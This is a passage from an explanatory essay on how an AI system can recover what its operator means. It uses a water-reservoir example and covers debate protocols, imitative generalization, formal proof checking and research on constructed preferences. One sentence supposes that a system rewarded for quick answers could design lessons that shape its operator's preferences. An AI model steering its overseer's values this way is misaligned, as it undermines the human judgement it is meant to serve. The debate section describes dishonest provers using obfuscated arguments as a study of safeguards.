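Here *p* is the estimator's probability, and *t* is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not. The number *a* is 1 if the prover labelled the estimate too low, −1 if it labelled the estimate too high, and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds have smaller payoffs and replace the person's judgement with the estimator's own probabilities for the smaller claims, so the prover can also gain by exposing inconsistencies. The prover starts with a small reward if the estimator's opening estimate favours the prover's answer.

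Suppose a dishonest prover splits the possible factors of a number into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The prover and the estimator both know that exactly one of the claims is false, but neither knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 75 per cent chance of being true and still give zero chance that all four are true. If the prover says that one of the estimates is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average it gains nothing.

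Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ, to measure how fragile an argument is. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 1,000 claims all to be true, ρ is 1,000.

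The first result concerns a prover that has a correct answer, can answer every smaller question correctly, and has an argument with a known ρ. If the splitting goes *d* levels deep, this prover can expect to gain at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. The second result is that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average gain to

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

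where η is a margin as small as we like. On average, therefore, a prover can't profit from false answers, even if its arguments are obfuscated. A smaller η requires more computing power, and so does splitting an answer into more claims. The researchers' limit on the size of the estimator includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

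Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The corrected protocol rejects a correct answer if every argument for it is too fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail. It might reject a correct verdict on a sample that scores 2.61 when the limit is 2.6, because a small error in one reading could reverse the verdict.

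The proofs also treat people's judgement of the smallest questions as the truth. This is reasonable when the question is whether a fish is alive. But if the smallest question is "Is this sample clean?", the operator will say yes without noticing trell, and the debate will show only that they said yes. Debate could help the company find out what trell does to fish, but the system would still have to ask the operator whether they mind.

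### Searching for the right instructions

Christiano has also proposed a scheme called imitative generalization, in which a system searches for a text that people can read before they label new cases. The best text *z* is the one that maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the text *z*. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that someone who has read *z* gives to the correct label *y* for a known example *x*. People could never read all the candidate texts, so the search uses models trained on human judgements instead.

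In a simple example, people who don't know dog breeds have some labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A classifier could learn to label as a husky any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half. A text stating this rule might let people label the old photographs as accurately as a text describing a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People find the second text far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies, so the search would choose it. They would then use it to label some new photographs, and a model would learn to imitate those labels. The aim is to get the labels people would give if they had studied all the data, without training a human simulator.

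Plausibility determines which text wins only when the texts fit the examples about equally well. Suppose people find the wolf text 1,000 times as plausible as the snow text, which adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to its total. Readers of the wolf text give each correct label a probability of 0.90, and readers of the snow text give it 0.97, so the snow text gains about 0.075 per photograph. The wolf text still has the higher total with 50 photographs, but the snow text is ahead with 100.

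In the reservoir case, rules A and B both fit all 200 marks. Rule A's text says that water is clean when a few contaminants are low, while rule B's text gives forty numbers to multiply and add. The operator would find rule A's text much more plausible, so the search would choose rule A. This would not be evidence that trell is harmless, since the operator would judge the texts the same way if trell were poisonous.

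The search could do better with examples that rule A doesn't explain, such as decades of records of sick fish. It might then select a text about trell because the text helped people predict which fish fell ill, but that text could be very long. A blind person with only written instructions for recognising a husky would have to work through the photograph pixel by pixel. If the text about trell were ten million words long, the operator would need nearly 17 working weeks to read it at 250 words a minute. Debaters could help the operator find the relevant parts, but they might also use obfuscated arguments.

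Another option is to search for a network together with a description of what each part detects. Someone labelling dogs could use a detector for floppy ears without working out how to recognise an ear. But a description can be wrong and still fit the known examples, as when a snow detector is labelled "husky". People might notice that mistake because they would expect ears and tails to affect the answer, but they have no such expectations about trell.

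If the winning text was too strange to understand, the operator might follow its instructions like the clerk with pencil and paper. Their labels would then match rule B but would be no evidence of what they want. If the text did make trell understandable, the operator would have learned the concept from it.

### Acting only where the rules agree

The company could avoid the question by releasing only water that both rules classify as clean. In the running example, this leaves 8 per cent of samples undecided. A company that supplies 50 million litres a day would hold back an average of 4 million litres a day, or about 29 days' supply over a year.

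A KWIK learner can use a person's labels for such cases to rule out hypotheses. But this operator's labels don't show which rule they want, so the company would have to keep holding back 8 per cent of its water indefinitely.

The company would also hold back more water as the number of rival rules grew. If ten rival rules each independently disagreed with rule A on 8 per cent of the samples that rule A calls clean, all the rules would agree on only 0.92¹⁰, or 43 per cent, of those samples. The company would hold back more than half of its otherwise acceptable water, and could still release something harmful that none of the rules detected.

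Holding back the disputed water also favors one rule. All of that water is clean under rule A and none of it is under rule B, so a company that refuses to release it is following rule B. This differs from adopting rule B only if the company has a third option, such as storing the water until it can finish a trial with fish. Storage works well with this route because the operator may be able to answer a question about consequences a month later.

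In a drought, the disputed samples might all come from the same dry month, and holding back those batches could leave a hospital short of water. After heavy rain, holding water back could put the dam at risk. Suppose that holding back a batch normally does 1 unit of harm, and that releasing it would do 1,000 units if the operator would have objected to trell. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance of an objection is above 1 in 1,000. In a drought that raises the harm of holding back to 100 units, the chance would have to be above 1 in 10. The company still needs some estimate of what the operator would want, though a rough one may be enough.

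### Proofs that people can check but not follow

The company might instead accept a verdict that passed a reliable check, even if nobody understood the reasoning behind it. An Asimov Press essay points out that people already trust chess programs whose moves they don't understand. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The essay describes a "legibility problem", in which AI systems produce scientific knowledge that doesn't fit human concepts, and argues that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret. Metformin shows that people can deploy a discovery they only partly understand, but the essay notes that the drug came out of a long series of human experiments. With both chess and metformin, people also knew what would count as success.

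Mathematics allows a much stricter check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems came with code that a computer can check for logical consistency.

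OpenAI used a proof checker called Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean and understands the theorem's statement can therefore accept the theorem without following the proof. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying 83 by 97.

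Manuscripts without Lean code need human readers, and many run to over 100 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that bad mathematicians used to be recognisable by their bad writing, but that this no longer works because of AI. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unchecked results could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised on the release had not endorsed the findings. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because if about two thirds of the manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, three withdrawn at random would all lack them 29 per cent of the time. A better reason to trust Lean is that it checks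 every step.

But Lean checks only what someone has written in its language. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and released a written version, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the code is not a faithful translation. In one place, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

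People could find this mismatch because they understood what both versions claimed. For the reservoir, someone would have to write a formal definition of "clean" before Lean could check anything. The company could use rule A as the definition and prove that its controls release only clean water, while another company could use rule B and prove the same about different controls. Lean would accept both proofs, because each theorem is true under its own definition. Neither proof would show which definition the operator had in mind, and operators couldn't judge which one matched what they meant without knowing whether trell mattered to them.

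Mathematicians' reactions to the results also show that a correct answer may leave out something people wanted. Hindustan Times's *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that one of the October results would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. But after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of that medal had published an open letter warning that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Tao shared a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics described the October release as a show of power rather than scholarship.

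The complaint arises because "solving a problem" is ambiguous. It can mean only establishing whether a statement is true, or also helping people understand why. Proofs written by people usually did both, so no one could tell from past examples which one mathematicians wanted. The machine proofs established truth without helping people understand it, and mathematicians could object at once because they already had a concept of understanding.

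## Whether the operator has an answer to give

Unlike the mathematicians, who already valued understanding, the reservoir operator may have no view to report. Suppose the lessons teach the operator to spot trell in any sample, but the operator still doesn't know what to say when the system asks whether "clean" means free of trell. According to premise 5, this may well happen.

### Settled, path-dependent and missing answers

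Suppose a trial shows that trell makes infants ill. The operator wasn't thinking of trell when they marked the 200 samples, but they already wanted water that infants could drink. Once they hear about the trial, that value settles the question in favour of rule B, whatever order they learn the facts in. If the trial showed instead that trell affects nothing they care about, their values would favour rule A, because rule B costs money. Either way, the operator has a settled answer, although they couldn't have given it before hearing the result.

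Now suppose chemists discover that water with trell once passed through a sewage works upstream and came out harmless. An operator who thinks first about where the water has been may feel disgusted and choose rule B. If the same operator thinks first about how all water has been through something unpleasant, they may choose rule A. Both conclusions would be sincere, and neither has to involve a mistake. The answer is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on which thought came first.

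Finally, suppose trell helps one rare species of fish and slowly drives out another. The operator wants to keep both, cannot rank them, and gets no further by thinking about it. If the operator were merely indifferent, a saving of £1 a year would decide the matter, but here the operator would find it irrelevant. The psychologist David Krantz, quoted in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, suggests that people have many goals with no common measure, so their ranking of options may have gaps. If the choice between the two fish falls into such a gap, the operator has no answer to give.

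Premise 5 holds when the operator has no answer but fails when the operator has a settled one. It is harder to say whether a path-dependent answer counts as a preference the operator had all along. Experiments on how people state their preferences suggest that such answers may be common.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it an article of faith among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, which careful questions can bring out. Two psychologists, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a simple way to challenge it. They showed 173 male students pairs of bets like this one:

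- **Safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **Risky bet:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73 per cent) asked more for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

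Carelessness would probably have produced mistakes in both directions, but 83 per cent of the students never made the opposite reversal. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them, so they don't seem to have been indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

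The students in this experiment played for imaginary money. In another, 14 students played for real winnings, and 11 of them reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student. He had chosen the safe bet three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. Someone could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers pressed 11 students about such inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing about a trade like this one, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

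Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). When players had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the risky one higher 81 per cent of the time. When they had chosen the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 10 per cent of the time.

### How far the reversals extend

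Economists had strong reason to doubt these results because their theories assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how someone asks about them. Slovic reports that David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 that they openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They considered 13 possible flaws, including that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, and still found many reversals. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

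In these later results, practice may have helped people discover what they really preferred, or the penalties may have trained them to be consistent. A 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman can also be read in two ways. In about 90 per cent of reversals, people's prices conflicted with how they chose between the same bets and a sum of cash, mostly because they had overpriced the risky bet. A defender of stable preferences could say that choices reveal what people want and prices measure it badly. Slovic cautions that "overpricing" means only that the price disagrees with the choice, not that the choice is the true preference.

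The operator's situation is more like the casino than the markets, because the operator answers an unfamiliar question once and nobody corrects the answer. The wording could therefore matter a great deal. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67 per cent picked that programme. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and going by their figures, only 4 per cent would have picked it. The water company could similarly ask which rule the operator prefers, or how large a rise in bills would make the two rules equally good. The operator would probably give more weight to purity when answering the first question and to money when answering the second.

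None of this suggests that operators would change their minds about making infants ill. The researchers matched the bets in each pair, so small differences in method could change which bet people preferred. The experiments are good evidence that people's answers vary when the options are close or hard to compare, as in the sewage example, but weak evidence that they lack settled answers in other cases.

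### Whoever chooses the lesson

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. An operator who has just learned about trell would have to do this using mostly what the lesson provided. A lesson on the sewage works could open with the pipe that leads out of it or with a chart of household bills. Both lessons could be accurate and complete, and the operator could pass a simulatability test after either, but the operator's answer might still depend on which lesson they received.

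Teaching an operator the concept can create the preference that the system then records, so whoever designs the lesson influences that preference. The system itself might design the lesson. If it had been rewarded in training for resolving queries quickly, it might come to favour lessons that lead to quick, confident answers, even without aiming to manipulate the operator.

The company could estimate the size of this effect by giving two versions of the lesson to two large groups of people who resemble the operator. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other chose rule B, then at least 40 per cent of such people, apart from sampling error, would have answered differently after the other lesson. If 95 per cent of both groups chose rule B, at most 10 per cent would have answered differently. The operator's answer would then probably be the same after either lesson, though a third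 version that nobody thought of might still change it.

Doctors face a related difficulty when they ask patients to consent to treatment. The philosopher MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, argues that a doctor who informs a patient and frames the options helps construct the patient's preferences. He thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, consider surveys that ask people what they would pay for things like wetlands or better water quality. According to Slovic, they want the designers to see themselves as architects who help build a defensible set of values, rather than archaeologists who uncover one. This seems good advice for the company, but following it would mean giving up the claim that the answer existed before the lesson.

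### Paul on choices that change the chooser

Learning a concept may also change what a person values, which raises the question of whether they can sensibly decide about trell beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied a similar problem with larger stakes. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally choose whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

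1. To choose rationally, a person must estimate the value and probability of each outcome, and take the option with the highest expected value.
2. When someone chooses by imagining parenthood, the values depend mainly on what each outcome would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a child is like before they have one.
4. So a person without children cannot estimate the value of having one.
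5. So a choice made on this basis is not rational, whether the person decides for or against.

To support the third step, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether she will find it joyous or frightening. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She thinks having a child is transformative in both ways for most people.

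Many critics reject the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that people can learn a good deal about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul replied that such people have already had the transformative experience. This reply protects her claim but limits it to fewer people. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining babysitting, so someone with a good enough imagination could do it. Her argument is less convincing in the case of someone born blind who is considering surgery to gain sight.

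Other critics accept that people can't know exactly what the experience is like, but deny that the fourth step follows. According to *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a person can still estimate the value of such an experience, because partial resemblances to familiar experiences are often enough to judge how likely they are to find it desirable. If Mary thought seeing red was equally likely to be worth 4 units of pleasure or −2 units, its expected value would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The water company needs the same sort of estimate to decide whether to hold back a batch, and could get one before the operator has learned anything about trell. But the choice of resemblances matters. Sarah Moss points out that statistics about other people help only someone who knows they aren't an exception.

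Like Mary, the operator can't say beforehand how they will feel about what they are about to learn. But Paul's second step mostly fails for the reservoir, because the operator has to decide what should be in the water, and how it feels to recognise trell matters little to that decision. They can also learn about infants or fish without the concept. A lesson could still be personally transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that universities seem to aim to transform their students in this way, and Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, argues that even a familiar experience can be transformative once a person's perspective lets them appreciate parts of it they had missed.

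Someone who learns to taste a fault in wine may stop enjoying bottles they used to like. They would have called the same wine good before, and it isn't obvious that either the earlier or the later judgment is wrong. Similarly, an operator who had happily drunk the water for twenty years might come to hate trell after studying it for months.

### When the picture of the world changes

Trell adds one distinction to the operator's picture of the water, but larger changes can undermine the terms in which people state their values. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of the world, which contains everyday objects such as coins, with one based on particle physics, which does not. The robot crashes because its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc, whose method of translating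 goals between models was described earlier, had called such an event an ontological crisis.

Dai thinks people face the same problem. They care about themselves and other people, and treat these as basic parts of the world, although physics describes only particles and fields. In practice, he says, people keep their old picture and values, and add rules of thumb for the few situations where they need physics. One reader commented that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Dai calls relying on such rules clever, but doubts that it would work in a future where, for example, many people have vast numbers of copies of themselves. He also thinks there may be no principled way to carry human values over to a new picture of the world.

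It is unclear how often people have come through a serious crisis of this kind. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. Dai replies that this is at most a mild crisis, because a world of people and matter is just the old picture without the gods. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose examples where what people would want seems fairly obvious, so published examples may make such crises look easier than they are.

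By this standard, trell is a small change. The operator can keep the word "clean" and add a rule about trell, which is the sort of patch Dai describes. But they may still not know what the rule should say. Another reader of Dai's post suspected that the usual problem is having too many acceptable translations of a value, rather than none.

### One heir or several

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, whom Filan interviewed in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, holds a similar view. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and "concept extrapolation" when they are extended to cover it. He thinks concept extrapolation is central to alignment, because no one has defined a word like "flourishing" precisely enough to cover every future an AI system could bring about.

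Armstrong doesn't think a concept always has exactly one correct extension. A car in a new colour is clearly still a car, and physicists had little choice about how to extend the concept of mass to relativity. But the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. For values, he denies that people have a hidden true essence that a good method would be bound to find. He sees a fairly direct line from the American declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it. He also suspects that if people rebuilt a system from their basic feelings about fairness, they might arrive at something quite different from legal equality. This suggests that the answer a whole civilisation reaches is path-dependent.

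When there are several heirs, Armstrong suggests that a system can combine them conservatively instead of choosing just one, for example by adding the logarithms of the values that each gives to an outcome. Suppose the company has £10 million to divide between removing trell and keeping bills low. One reading of the operator's values counts only the *x* million spent on trell, while the other counts only the remaining 10 − *x*. A plain sum is 10 however the company divides the money, so it doesn't favour any division. But log *x* + log (10 − *x*) is highest at *x* = 5 and falls steeply if either purpose gets almost nothing. This method therefore gives some weight to both readings, whereas a system that acts only where both rules agree does nothing when they differ.

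Filan objected that two readings might be exact opposites. In his example, a high bank balance is always good on one reading, but on the other it becomes bad once the chain of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Beyond that point, the readings have nothing in common to combine. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless a person's behaviour hints at them. He accepted that conservative mixing is a placeholder and that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values. The company could face such an opposition with a single batch of water, which it must either release or hold back. There may be no filter that would allow a compromise.

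### What should count as the answer

One simple policy is to accept what the operator says now, before any lesson. This respects the person who set the task and gives the system no chance to shape their values. But if trell makes infants ill, an operator who says "clean" today would be horrified to learn that the company had acted on that answer. The betting experiments also suggest that two reasonable ways of asking could get opposite replies, so the operator may have no single answer to accept.

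A second policy is to use the answer the operator would give if they were better informed. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a version of this for humanity as a whole. Roughly, an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wants agreed. The idea also works well for one person with a false belief. If someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, they presumably want box B.

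It also works for trell if the operator's answer is settled. If the answer is path-dependent, there are many better-informed versions of the operator, and they disagree. The one who first learned about the sewage pipe wants rule B, while the one who first learned about bills wants rule A. Both end up knowing the same facts, so more information cannot settle the disagreement. Someone would have to choose which version to consult, and that choice would determine the answer. A system could instead act only when all versions agree, but then it would have no instruction in exactly the cases where the operator needed to decide something. Paul's work raises the further worry that an operator changed by months of study might be too different from the present one to speak for them.

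The company could instead ask the operator to make a choice, then record it as a new decision. The record would show that the 200 marks did not settle whether trell mattered, that the operator chose rule B on a certain date, and which lesson they had taken. Of the three policies, only this one lets the company be honest when the operator has no existing answer. It also lets the company revisit the choice without arguing about what the operator originally meant.

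The strongest objection to treating the answer as a new choice is that the system asked what its existing instructions meant, and the operator responded by issuing another one. The operator may have the authority to explain the existing instructions but not to make a new policy for everyone who drinks the water. Calling the choice new would also be wrong when the answer was already settled, because an operator who wanted infants to be safe all along has only applied that value to a new fact. Recording the lesson makes its influence visible but doesn't remove it. A town council unhappy with rule B could at least read the record, ask for a lesson that began with the bills, and see whether the operator still made the same choice.
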